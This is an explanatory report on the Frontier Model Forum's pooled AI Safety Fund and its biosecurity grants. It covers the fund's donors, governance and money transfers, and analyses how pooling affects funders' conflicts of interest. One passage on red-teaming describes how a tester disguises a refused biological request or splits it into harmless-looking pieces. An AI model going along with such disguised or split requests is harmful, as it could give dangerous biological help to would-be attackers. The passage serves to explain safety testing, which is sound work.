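# The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund and Pooled Industry Money for Biosecurity Research

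## What the AI Safety Fund is and who pays for it

The AI Safety Fund is a pool of just over $10 million for grants to outside researchers who study the dangers of the most capable AI models. The AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with four philanthropic partners. Part of the money has gone to biosecurity research, mainly on whether an AI model could help someone cause biological harm.

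The companies that pay into the AI Safety Fund also make the products under study. When a single company funds research on its own product, it has a conflict of interest, because it has some power over work whose findings may cost it money. The fund instead pools money from several competing companies and from donors that sell no AI models, so no grant comes from a single donor. Whether this makes the research more trustworthy depends partly on how much each donor gave, and there is almost no public information about that.

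### The Frontier Model Forum

The same four companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, on 26 July 2023. In their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to use their technical expertise to advance evaluations and benchmarks and to build a public library of solutions. The Forum defines a frontier model on its *Our mission* page as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. It chose this definition so that the term would cover more than the single best model at any given time.

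The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation under American tax law, the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Such organisations exist to further their members' common interests, whereas charities must serve the public. The Forum says that it provides public benefits and does not lobby, but it does respond when government agencies ask for comment. Its *Publications* page lists five such responses between September 2024 and March 2026, including one on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its board.

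The Frontier Model Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models, publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, and promise to fund the Forum for at least three years. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, it must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations.

*The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), written testimony by the Forum's executive director to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, gives the newest full list of members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the second half of 2026, the Forum published *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, a scheme for rating attacks on AI safeguards, with approving statements from executives at all of these companies except Meta. That omission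 is weak evidence that Meta has left, and the Forum has announced no departure, so six remains the best count for late 2026. Of the six, the Forum lists only its four founders among the fund's donors. It does not list Amazon or Meta, although both have seats on the board of the body that now manages the fund.

### The announcement and the money

The Frontier Model Forum announced the fund on 25 October 2023 in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Meserole, previously of the Brookings Institution, was the Forum's first executive director. The Forum said the money would support independent researchers at universities, research institutes and startups around the world, mainly to develop new ways of evaluating models for dangerous capabilities. The Meridian Institute, a US nonprofit, ran the fund until the institute closed in 2025, and the Forum has managed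 it since.

Two of the four philanthropic partners, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, grew out of older technology fortunes. The other two were individuals, each with ties to one of the four companies behind the fund. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype, was an early investor in Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page now lists Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that Schmidt co-founded, in place of Schmidt himself.

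The Forum has not been consistent about the total. It gave a figure of over $10 million in 2023 and again on 11 December 2025, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), published the same month, describes the fund as a $12 million initiative. The two rounds of grants come to a little more than $9.2 million. That would leave about $800,000 of a $10 million fund, or nearly $2.8 million of a $12 million one, before the costs of running it. Neither document states the balance or those costs. Either total is large relative to the Forum's own operating revenue, which was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025.

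A bigger gap is that the Forum doesn't say in any of these documents how the total was split between the companies and the philanthropists, or among the four companies. In 2023 it named all eight donors and gave one sum for them together, and in the annual report it listed them under two headings, again without amounts. The companies may have given nine-tenths of the money or one-tenth. The four may have paid equally, or one may have paid most of the corporate share, which would make the fund rather like single-company funding. If the philanthropists gave most of the money, the companies would have less leverage from threatening to stop paying. Anyone who argues that pooling protects research from its funders has to assume something about these proportions, and nobody outside the fund can check that assumption.

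### The White House pledge

Besides the need for research, the Forum cited a White House commitment as a reason for the fund. Seven AI companies met President Biden in July 2023 over voluntary safeguards, and four of them formed the Forum the following week, according to AIwire's *Frontier Model Forum* page. At the White House, the companies pledged, among other things, to make it easier for third parties to discover and report vulnerabilities in their AI systems. The Forum called the fund "an important part of fulfilling this commitment" because it would give outsiders money to evaluate and understand frontier systems.

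The fund only partly fulfills the pledge. An outsider who wants to find a flaw in a company's model needs money, sufficient access to the model, some assurance that the company will not retaliate, and someone at the company who will read the report. A grant provides only the money. Much of the work the fund set out to pay for was also on evaluation methods, and a researcher can design a good test without finding a vulnerability in a particular product.

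The link meant that the companies could benefit as soon as they had paid, by pointing to the fund as a promise kept, whatever the grantees went on to find. In that respect, their interest in the fund's existence was separate from their interest in its results. This is mildly reassuring, though they would have benefited in the same way from research that never found anything awkward.

### Why AI developers worry about biology

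Biosecurity means protecting people, animals and crops from the deliberate misuse of dangerous organisms, which includes keeping the organisms and the know-how away from people who would misuse them. Laboratory staff use the term "biosafety" only for preventing accidents. The Forum uses it more loosely, for dangers that arise from what an AI model can do in biology, and is mostly concerned with misuse.

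To make a biological weapon, a person needs materials and equipment, knowledge of what to do, and the practical skill to work out why an experiment has failed and fix it. An AI model cannot provide a physical virus, but it may be able to supply knowledge, and perhaps some of the troubleshooting advice that a novice would otherwise have to get from an experienced colleague. The same help is valuable to a student working on a vaccine, so a developer cannot remove biology from a model without losing something useful. The Frontier Model Forum says in its annual report that frontier AI holds promise for medicine and the life sciences, but also risks amplifying existing biological threats and introducing new ones.

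The seriousness of the danger depends largely on how much of the difficulty is knowledge that a person can get from a screen, and how much is skill that comes only from lab work. If skill matters more, a model could answer every question correctly and still make little difference. Biology also gets more attention than most kinds of misuse because some pathogens spread from person to person, so a small group that succeeded once could harm a very large number of people.

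Developers also have a commercial interest in the results of biological capability tests. In May 2025, the Forum published a brief on the threshold at which a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum also requires its members to have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a model's release. A test can therefore leave a developer with extra safeguards to add, annoyed customers among legitimate biologists, or a late launch while a rival goes ahead, so it matters who pays for the tests.

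### How researchers test a model

The cheapest instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Because every model faces the same items, researchers can compare models and follow progress over time, as Meserole explained to Congress. He also said that many public benchmarks are close to saturation, meaning that so many models score near the top that the scores no longer show which is more capable. Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, completed every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises. Meserole was discussing computer security, but both points also apply to biology. In addition, a high score on written questions about viruses shows that a model has certain knowledge, but not what a person could accomplish with it.

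In red-teaming, testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The term comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. The Frontier Model Forum defined red-teaming in 2023 as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. In a biological exercise, a tester might ask a model for help with a restricted procedure and, if it refuses, disguise the request or split it into small, harmless-looking pieces. A single success proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one proves much less, since a more patient or skilful attacker might have succeeded.

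An uplift study measures people instead of models. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance at a task that comes from having an AI model, compared with not having it. In the usual design the researchers divide participants at random into two groups, set both the same task, and give only one group the model. The uplift is then

uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate without it).

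Suppose that 20 of 100 participants succeed with the model and 10 of 100 without it. The uplift is ten percentage points, but one could also say that the model doubled the success rate, which gives a rather different impression. The result also depends on what the comparison group may use. A model will look more powerful if that group has only a textbook than if it has an internet connection and a good search engine. Of the three methods, this one comes closest to answering the question that matters for biosecurity, but it is also the slowest and most expensive, particularly if the task involves real laboratory work.

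### From 2023 to late 2026

Little news of the fund has appeared since 2025. As of August 2026, the latest item on the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page was the December 2025 announcement of grantees. The Forum says the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research, but its list of releases through July 2026 includes no new call for proposals or recipients.

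Three of the four founding companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have begun planning another joint body, separate from the fund. They want to launch an organisation for AI safety standards, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that their model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, and that they had first wanted federal oversight.

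- **July 2023:** Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House; four of them found the Forum on 26 July.
- **25 October 2023:** The Forum announces the AI Safety Fund, with over $10 million.
- **1 April 2024:** The Forum publishes news of the fund's first round of research grants.
- **20 May 2024:** Amazon and Meta join the Forum.
- **Late 2024:** The fund invites proposals in biosecurity and three other fields.
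- **June 2025:** Meridian announces that it will close, and the Forum takes over the fund.
- **11 December 2025:** The Forum names 11 new grantees.
- **4 June 2026:** Meserole testifies to Congress that the Forum has allocated more than $10 million for research and evaluations.
- **31 July 2026:** The Forum issues a brief on AI agents and biological tools.
- **September 2026:** The Information reports the plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI.
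- **Second half of 2026:** The Forum releases its scheme for rating attacks on AI safeguards and invites comments until 21 December.

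## How pooling could weaken a funder's conflict of interest, and where it could not

One can work out how pooling would affect a funder's conflict of interest under different splits of contributions, even without knowing how much each donor paid into the AI Safety Fund. Much depends on whether a finding would hurt one company or all of them, and on who can block its publication.

### Where a payer can influence research

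A funder can influence which questions researchers ask, which of them get money, how they do the work, and what they publish. Medical researchers already treat all four as possible sources of bias. The guideline *Strengthening the reporting of observational studies in epidemiology using mendelian randomisation (STROBE-MR)* asks authors to disclose whether a funder helped to develop the research question, select the investigators, analyse the data or approve the manuscript. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which covers plans for randomised trials, asks them to state any authority the funder has over design, conduct, analysis and reporting.

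Heiss and Freiling (2026) write in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* that influence often begins with the choice of question, because a funder can set the agenda through its calls for proposals. The resulting research may be sound. Coca-Cola paid for studies of how sedentary habits contribute to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, but the research drew attention away from cigarettes. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this "industrial distraction" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. An AI developer could similarly pay for good studies of how DNA suppliers screen orders, but no studies of its own model.

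A funder can also get favourable results without asking anyone for them. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), a study of propaganda in scientific communities, describes a strategy that Holman and Bruner had named "industrial selection", in which the funder finds and supports scientists whose existing methods, which may be sound, tend to produce the results it prefers. In cardiology, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount, drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective, and many of these scientists became prominent because of that money. In biosecurity, a funder hoping for low estimates of danger might back teams that watch novices struggle in a laboratory, and one hoping for high estimates might back teams that write exam questions, though both are legitimate ways to study the problem.

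A funder that takes part in the research can tilt the result through technical choices. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the standards of proof in several studies involving Meta. When the company's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted p-values below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce so large an effect less than a tenth of the time. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, which Meta ran with academics, used stricter corrections. One of them found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and the adjusted figure was 0.076, so the researchers deemed the fall not significant, though it would have passed the looser test. Strict corrections are good practice when a study measures many outcomes, so no single choice here is improper, but the worry is that findings of benefit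 had to meet a lower standard than findings of harm.

Lastly, a funder may be able to delay, cut or stop a report. In biosecurity, it has an unusually respectable reason to do so, because some results would help someone do harm. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company withheld a report for safety or to avoid embarrassment.

Good methods do not solve the problem. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, a paper on research ethics, cites evidence that sponsored studies in several industries favour the sponsor's product, even after allowing for other biases in the methods. It suggests that the sponsor's influence may come through the framing of the question, how researchers actually carry out the study, or incomplete reporting. A careful reader of a published study could miss all of these.

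### Separate losses and shared losses

Pooling can help only if the payers want different things. A payer's stake in a finding is what it would gain or lose if the finding came out. A company's firm-specific stake is what it would gain or lose relative to its rivals, for instance if customers switched. Its shared stake is what all the paying companies would gain or lose together, for instance through regulation.

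Suppose, purely for illustration, that companies A, B, C and D pay equal amounts into a pool. A study finds that A's model is the most dangerous of the four. This costs A 6 units and gives each rival 2. If A had paid for the study alone, the payer's stake would have been −6. The pool's average stake is

(−6 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 4 = 0.

Now suppose the study finds that every company's model is dangerous, and that each company loses 4 because legislators tighten the rules for all of them. The average is

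(−4 − 4 − 4 − 4) ÷ 4 = −4,

which is exactly the stake of a company paying alone. Spreading the cost over four companies has done nothing to the conflict of interest, because all four would prefer the same answer.

Many findings would combine the two. If a study showed that all four models were dangerous and that A's was the worst, A might lose 10 units and the others 2 each. The average would again be −4, so pooling would remove 6 of A's 10 units. In general, each company's stake is the group average plus that company's deviation from it. The deviations add up to zero, so a pool with equal shares cancels them and leaves the average unchanged.

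Equal shares matter a good deal here. If A paid 70% of the money and its rivals 10% each, and their influence followed their money, the pool's stake in the finding against A would be

0.7 × (−6) + 0.3 × 2 = −3.6.

That is more than half what it would be if A paid for everything. The AI Safety Fund could be close to either case.

The example also assumes that bad news about one company helps its rivals, which may be wrong. In 2015 American regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated that the scandal cut the US sales of other German carmakers, including BMW and Mercedes-Benz, by about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion. Some buyers did leave Volkswagen for its competitors, but the damage to the reputation of German cars outweighed this. If a finding against A harmed each rival by 1 instead of benefiting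 it by 2, the pool's average stake would be −2.25. One car scandal is weak evidence about AI, and a research report is usually a smaller event than a criminal fraud. Still, people who read that one chatbot had helped someone make a pathogen might well become warier of all chatbots.

The most important results in biosecurity are likely to affect all AI developers. For example, a clear finding that AI models make it easier for a novice to produce a virus could bring costly rules for the whole industry. A finding that one company's safeguards are weaker than another's affects those companies specifically. Pooling would therefore add more credibility to research comparing companies' safeguards than to research on how dangerous the technology is.

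The funders' shared interest could also favor findings of high risk. Developers that have spent years warning about biological misuse may welcome evidence that they were right, particularly if new rules would be harder on smaller competitors outside the pool. Pooling their money would then leave an average bias toward finding risk, and readers would have to watch for exaggeration.

### Donors with no stake

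Money from philanthropists can reduce the shared part, which pooling among companies can't do. Suppose the philanthropists neither gain nor lose from any finding, so their stake is 0. If they provide half of the money, the pool's stake in the finding that every model is dangerous shrinks from −4 to −2. If they provide nine-tenths, it shrinks to −0.4, and if they provide one-tenth, it is still −3.6. It doesn't reach zero as long as the companies provide any of the money.

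This arithmetic holds only if influence is proportional to money, and often it is not. A philanthropist who pays half the bill but has no say in choosing grants does not dilute the companies' influence, while a company that pays a small share but sits on the selection committee may have a great deal of it. A stake of exactly 0 is also an idealisation, since a donor who owns shares in A bears part of A's loss, and one who has campaigned about the dangers of AI may hope for alarming results.

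### When one payer can block a result

If any single payer can stop a report, publication depends on the stake of the payer with the most to lose, not on the average stake. When the finding is against A, that stake is A's −6. A could block the report even though B, C and D would each gain 2 and a philanthropist would be happy to publish.

| Finding | A pays alone | B pays alone | Four companies pay equally | Companies pay half, philanthropists half | Four companies pay, any one can block |
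|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's model is the most dangerous | −6 | +2 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Every company's model is dangerous | −4 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 |

If any company in a pool can block a report, pooling could be worse over several studies than having each company pay separately. Suppose four reports each name a different company as the most dangerous. A company paying alone would want to stop only the report about itself. In the pool, each company would stop the report about itself, and none of the four would be published.

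A company with the right to block findings does not always suppress them. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, which could veto the review or redact any of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback led only to minor changes, which did not affect the review's conclusions.

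The following month, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a House of Commons committee that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. METR takes no payment for such assessments (METR, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*), so Anthropic's leverage came from its control of access and publication.

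Changing who pays would not have removed that leverage, and a pool might strengthen the motive for secrecy. A company that worries about helping other developers has more reason to keep confidential material from researchers if its rivals help run the fund and may see the researchers' drafts.

The blocking rule can also arise informally. Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which raised the same problem of keeping rivals involved, though it was not a pooled fund. None of the four could veto the public report, but each could redact non-public information about itself, or leave unannounced before approving the use of that information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the need for good working relationships as a reason for allowing companies to leave unannounced. METR also tried not to invite "salient comparisons between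 companies on capabilities or safety."

Comparisons between companies produce the firm-specific findings on which pooling should work best, but the worked example suggests why companies might agree to avoid them. A company that expects to come out worst in one comparison out of four will lose 6 once and gain 2 three times, so it breaks even. If it fears the loss more than it values the gains, it will prefer that nobody makes the comparisons, and its rivals will too. The pool would then never pay for a study that raised a firm-specific conflict, so it would have none to cancel.

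### The best case for pooling

Biosecurity researchers need benchmarks that every developer will accept. If one company pays for a test and its model does well, rivals will suspect that the questions favored it, and they may be right. A test funded jointly by four competitors is harder to dismiss, because the other three would have had reason to object to a bias towards any one of them. All four can then report results on the same scale, which is valuable even if they share an interest in how people interpret the scores.

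Companies that share costs can also fund research that none of them would pay for alone. Suppose a study costs $1 million and is worth $400,000 to each of four companies, perhaps because it saves them from designing their own tests. None would pay the full $1 million, but if they split it equally, each pays $250,000 and comes out $150,000 ahead. This matters most for large uplift studies, whose results are useful to every developer.

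Researchers may also find it easier to be candid when they have no single funder to please. Heiss and Freiling cite reciprocity theory, which holds that even small gifts can make people feel indebted and return the favor without noticing. A grantee who deals with an administrator, and has never met anyone from the company whose model is being tested, has less reason to feel personally indebted.

The literature on auditing offers support for this. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on third-party audits of AI, finds significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund, compared with letting companies pay their own. Heiss and Freiling propose independent agencies that would collect money from industry, run the calls for proposals and decide which projects to fund. Both schemes, however, are meant to take decisions away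 from the companies. A fund can pool money and still leave those decisions with its donors, while a single company can give them up by handing its money to an independent body without conditions. The arguments for these schemes are good reasons to separate the payer from the researcher, but weaker reasons to prefer several payers to one.

There is little direct evidence on whether pooling weakens a funder's conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, discusses funding pools and industry levies as alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors, but it says the evidence on these models is limited and recommends none of them. In medicine, rivals rarely fund a trial together. *Current Issues on Research Conducted to Improve Women's Health* cites an analysis in which only three of 182 funded trials had several sponsors with competing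 interests.

### The best case against it

The main objection is that the companies still share an interest in the results, and pooling may increase its influence. When four companies fund research separately, a scientist who offends one of them can apply to the other three. If they put all their money into one pool, there is nobody else in the industry to ask. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that outside assessors may already avoid findings that could cost them future access to a developer's models. A scientist who relied on a pool for money would have similar reasons to be careful. This problem is less serious if the companies also keep making their own grants, or if governments and independent foundations fund the field too.

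Pooling also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Journalists can ask a single company why it refused to pay for a study of its own safeguards, but if a fund with eight donors leaves the subject out of its call for proposals, every donor can truthfully say the decision was not its own. Heiss and Freiling note that outsiders cannot see the private conversations in which companies shape research. They also warn that companies can make their influence permanent by creating or funding nonprofits, citing a research network sponsored by Coca-Cola and other food companies. A pooled fund can avoid this by publishing its rules, its reasons for choosing grants and the names of those who chose them.

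Free-riding, in which a company benefits from research that others have paid for, tends to keep pooled funds small. In the $1 million study example, a company gains $150,000 if it pays its quarter, but $400,000 if the other three cover the bill. Those three then pay about $333,000 each and still gain about $67,000 each. If a second company drops out, the remaining two would have to pay $500,000 each for something worth $400,000 to each of them, so the study does not happen. Amazon and Meta are not listed as donors to the AI Safety Fund, perhaps only because both joined the Forum after the fund began, but they can use any benchmark that its grantees publish.

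Good publicity gives companies some reason to contribute, but when the public sees only the donors' names, a small contribution earns as much credit as a large one. A compulsory levy on the whole industry, one of the options in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would prevent free-riding and stop companies from threatening to withdraw their money. The AI Safety Fund depends on voluntary payments, so its donors can decline to refill it if they dislike the results of the research it funds.

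## What the fund's documents say about who controls the money

Donors to the AI Safety Fund can decline to refill it, but the people who choose its grants and write its contracts have more direct power over the research. Until 2025, the Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund with advice from a committee that included company experts. The Frontier Model Forum now runs it, under a board of company executives. The fund's announcements, calls for proposals and tax filings describe the formal arrangements in some detail but contain much less about who actually made the decisions.

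### Meridian and the advisory committee

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum said that Meridian would administer the fund with support from an advisory committee of independent outside experts, experts from AI companies, and people with experience in grantmaking. It did not name the members or say whether they would vote on grants or only answer Meridian's questions. It also did not say how many seats each group would have. Company experts would have much less influence with two of fifteen seats than with five of ten.

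Meridian probably relied on the committee for technical judgment. According to the Meridian Institute's *About Meridian* page, it was founded in 1997 to work on conflicts over land, air and water. It later added technology and other subjects, but its staff were mainly facilitators, strategists and project coordinators. Such an organisation can run a fair process, but it needs others to judge whether a proposed virology test is any good. Experts at AI companies are among the people best placed to do that, so they may have had more influence than their number of seats suggests.

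In its launch notice, which the grant-listing site Granted AI reproduces, Meridian called the Forum a partner and said it planned to draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies. It also said the fund would set up an advisory board to guide the fund's strategy and priorities. The Forum's announcement has almost the same sentence about an advisory board for the Forum itself, so this may be a copying error. If it isn't, the advisers helped decide what the fund was for, as well as which proposals were technically sound.

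In April 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published an update from Meridian, which it called the fund's "independent administrator". The first round of grants was going to "solicited grantees", researchers the fund had approached. The update did not identify who chose these researchers, although that choice largely determined who got the money. Inviting researchers is a quick way to start a new fund, but it also makes it easy to pick scientists whose methods tend to produce results the funder would like. There is no sign in the documents that this happened, but they don't contain enough information for an outsider to rule it out.

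Meridian also restricted funding to research on models that companies had already released. This helps independent researchers, who can often test a released model as ordinary customers, without the developer's permission. But it also means the fund would not pay anyone to look for dangers in a model before its launch, when a bad result might cause an expensive delay.

### Meridian Prime

The fund's documents use the names Meridian Institute and Meridian Prime almost interchangeably, but they were separate legal entities. According to its final tax return, available through the nonprofit filings database Siviq, Meridian Prime was a 501(c)(3) charity formed in 2022 that provided sponsorship services and ran "a donor collaborative fund to further AI safety". It shared a board chair, Kevin Cavanaugh, and a Colorado post office box with the institute. Meridian Prime reported no employees, so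 the institute's staff presumably did the work.

The group had a third member, the Meridian Implementation Fund, which dates from 2007 and whose mission included lobbying, according to Siviq's *Meridian Implementation Fund* page. Cause IQ, a nonprofit database, lists Meridian Prime as the Implementation Fund's subordinate in its *Meridian Prime* entry, but it's unclear what that meant in practice. Their final returns list no directors in common, and Meridian Prime reported that nobody outside its board could appoint its directors or had to approve the board's decisions.

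That last detail is the best evidence for the fund's independence in this period, because it means no AI company had a formal right to appoint a director of the body holding the money. Meridian Prime also counted all eight of its directors as independent, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because on an American tax return the term mainly concerns whether directors have financial dealings with the organisation itself. For example, the Forum counted four of its five voting directors as independent in its return for the year to June 2024, also on Siviq, and these were apparently the four whom its member companies had appointed.

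Meridian Prime had a reasonably strict rule on conflicts of interest for its board. Directors disclosed their relationships and positions on a form, the chair or a designee ruled on doubtful cases, and anyone with a conflict had to abstain from voting on the matter. The return doesn't show whether the same rule applied to the fund's advisory committee, where the company experts sat.

The filings also give a little information about the donors' shares, though they do not show what the four companies paid. Meridian Prime received $12.86 million in contributions in the year to September 2024 and none in the three years before. Cause IQ lists two grants of $1 million each. One came from a fund belonging to Eric and Wendy Schmidt and was marked for the AI Safety Fund, so it would be about a tenth of a $10 million pool. The other was for general support and came from Founders Pledge, a charity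 that is not among the fund's listed donors. Without the Founders Pledge grant, the contributions come to $11.86 million, close to the $12 million in the Forum's annual report. This could be a coincidence, because Meridian Prime had other projects.

### The request for proposals

The fullest public statement of the fund's rules is Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024), a request for biosecurity proposals open from 18 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It offered up to $600,000 for projects of a year or less. Universities, nonprofits, independent researchers and "mission-driven" companies could apply.

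Meridian stated in the request that the fund was independent of its funders, and that critical views of them would not rule out an award. It repeated both statements in Meridian Prime's second *RFP* (2024), which covered research on AI agents and opened a month later. The promise has some value, because a scientist who had publicly attacked OpenAI could apply without assuming it was a waste of time, and could cite the promise if a reviewer objected.

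The promise is narrow, though, because it protects applicants' opinions, and an awkward finding can come from someone who has no opinion of the company. It also applies only to the award, so it does not protect a grantee whose results annoy a donor halfway through the project. Even during selection, a reviewer could hold criticism against an applicant as long as it did not lead to automatic rejection. Meridian also did not explain how the fund was independent when experts from AI companies were advising it.

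The one-year limit may have made researchers more dependent on the fund, because anyone who wanted to continue would soon need more money. Meridian partly addressed this by offering to show strong applications to other philanthropists if the applicant agreed. Pooling also risks leaving a rejected scientist with nobody else in the industry to ask. Meridian's offer could help with that, although Meridian decided which applications to pass on.

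Evaluators were to judge the proposals on eight criteria:

| Criterion | What the evaluators looked for |
|---|---|
| Impact | Practical improvements to safety measures for AI in biology |
| Feasibility | A clear timeline, milestones and plans for likely problems |
| Relevance | Direct application to frontier models and their deployment in biology |
| Peer review | A plan for getting feedback from other researchers and having them validate the findings |
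| Technical qualifications | A record in AI safety and biosecurity, or a well-scoped project, ideally with expert advisers |
| Ethics | Protocols for sensitive data and dangerous discoveries, and honesty towards collaborators |
| Equity | Progress on diversity in research, particularly for underserved groups |
| Accessibility | Open-source release, or a justification for limiting access |

Several of these criteria would make it harder for a donor to steer the research. The relevance criterion works against industrial distraction, since a study of DNA suppliers that involved no AI model would have scored badly. The peer review criterion brings in people the fund does not pay. The ethics criterion required applicants to write the plan for handling dangerous findings, so the researchers made the first proposal about what to keep secret.

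The impact criterion is harder to assess. Evaluators looked for results that someone, often an AI developer, could put into practice. This could favour tests the companies already want over tests they would rather not run. None of the criteria rewarded comparisons of different companies' safeguards, which is where pooling should add the most credibility, or covered applicants' own ties to AI companies.

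Meridian did not name the evaluators or give weights for the criteria. However, most pages of the biosecurity request carry a footer left over from a May 2024 draft of the fund's "terms of reference", apparently for technical reviewers. So Meridian had probably begun writing rules for its reviewers, which might have explained how much the company experts were allowed to do.

### The conflict policy and the grant agreement

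The fund's conflict-of-interest policy and standard grant agreement would have been more informative. Applicants had to be eligible under the policy and confirm that they could sign the agreement. Meridian linked to both on the fund's website but did not summarise either in the request, and the Forum does not reproduce them on its page about the fund. Their terms on recusal, publication and ownership therefore remain unknown.

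Applicants had to be eligible under the policy, so it must have covered their conflicts of interest in some way. It may also have covered the advisers' conflicts. If so, it might show whether an adviser from Google, for example, had to leave while the committee discussed a proposal to attack Google's model.

The agreement matters even more, because it would show whether a donor could read drafts, ask for changes, or delay a paper. In the earlier example of four companies with equal shares, giving each a right to block reports changed the pool's stake in a finding against company A from 0 to −6. So a single clause could cancel the whole benefit of pooling, whatever the donors' shares. Meridian's scoring preference for open release suggests that the agreement allowed publication, and in April 2024 it had made a general promise to put research outcomes on the fund's website, but both are weaker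 than a contractual right to publish.

Ownership affects what happens to a benchmark after the grant ends. If the fund owned the benchmark, it could decide who could use it, including any AI developers outside the Forum. If the researchers owned it, they could give it to a government or a rival company without asking the fund. An open-source licence would make ownership less important, but biosecurity applicants could easily justify restricting access.

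### Meridian's closure and the transfer

The Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May 2025 that it was closing for lack of money. It blamed a shrinking pipeline of projects and the funding environment for American nonprofits, and it planned to lay off most of its staff. In their tax returns, Meridian Prime and the Implementation Fund also cited a loss of federal funding and changes in philanthropic support. None of these explanations involves a dispute over the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum dates the announcement to June in its list of new grantees, its annual report and its fund page, but the institute's own notice is dated 12 May.

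Meridian Prime sent the Forum $7 million on 11 June, 30 days after the announcement, and another $554,260 on 12 August, according to the return on Siviq. The two transfers came to about two and a half times the Forum's operating revenue for the 2025 financial year. They also allow a better estimate of what the fund has left. If all the money belonged to the fund, and the Forum used it to pay for the second round of just over $5.2 million, at most about $2.35 million would remain before running costs.

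The return doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the rest of the accounts. Meridian Prime had $11.2 million in net assets at the end of September 2024, and the transfers it listed to the Forum and others total about $8.2 million. The remaining $3 million or so may have gone mostly to grantees from the first round, but the return lists zero for both grants and expenses in the final year. Meridian Prime explained that while it was closing, it lost important financial staff and access to its financial management system. It also reported no independent audit.

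The transfer moved money from a charity to a trade association. A charity that closes must generally pass its assets on for charitable purposes, so there was presumably some agreement about how the Forum could use the money. The Forum has not mentioned one in its descriptions of the change.

In a notice on its website, the AI Safety Fund explained the choice of the Forum by citing its "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to direct grants towards new safety concerns as they arose. The wording comes from a copy of the site at another address, so it is slightly less reliable than a page from the Forum itself, but it is consistent with the Forum's later accounts. The same page still described the fund as "independently administered by Meridian", and an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's page on the fund had also emphasized Meridian's independence. The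 fund was therefore promoting its closeness to the companies after previously promoting its independence from them.

### The Forum as manager

Each voting member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one person to the Forum's board, according to its tax return. The Forum's annual report lists six directors, one from each member company. Most have jobs in policy or public affairs. Anthropic's director is its head of global affairs, OpenAI's is its head of national security policy, and Google DeepMind's leads frontier policy and public affairs. The philanthropic donors have no seats on the board, and the report does not mention the advisory board that the Forum promised in 2023.

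The board oversees the Forum, but that does not necessarily mean it chooses the grants. Executive director Chris Meserole and his staff may have handled the second round without asking the board about individual proposals, or outside reviewers may have done most of the selection. The Forum said only that it had chosen 11 projects from over 100 proposals "through a rigorous review process".

The applicants submitted those proposals by January 2025, when the fund still had an outside administrator and described itself as independent of its funders. The Forum made the awards in November. Meridian's reviewers may have ranked the proposals before Meridian closed, in which case the Forum perhaps only approved their list. The transition notice is consistent with this, since it gave the Forum the job of announcing the results and did not mention choosing among the applicants. According to the annual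 report, however, the Forum awarded the grants.

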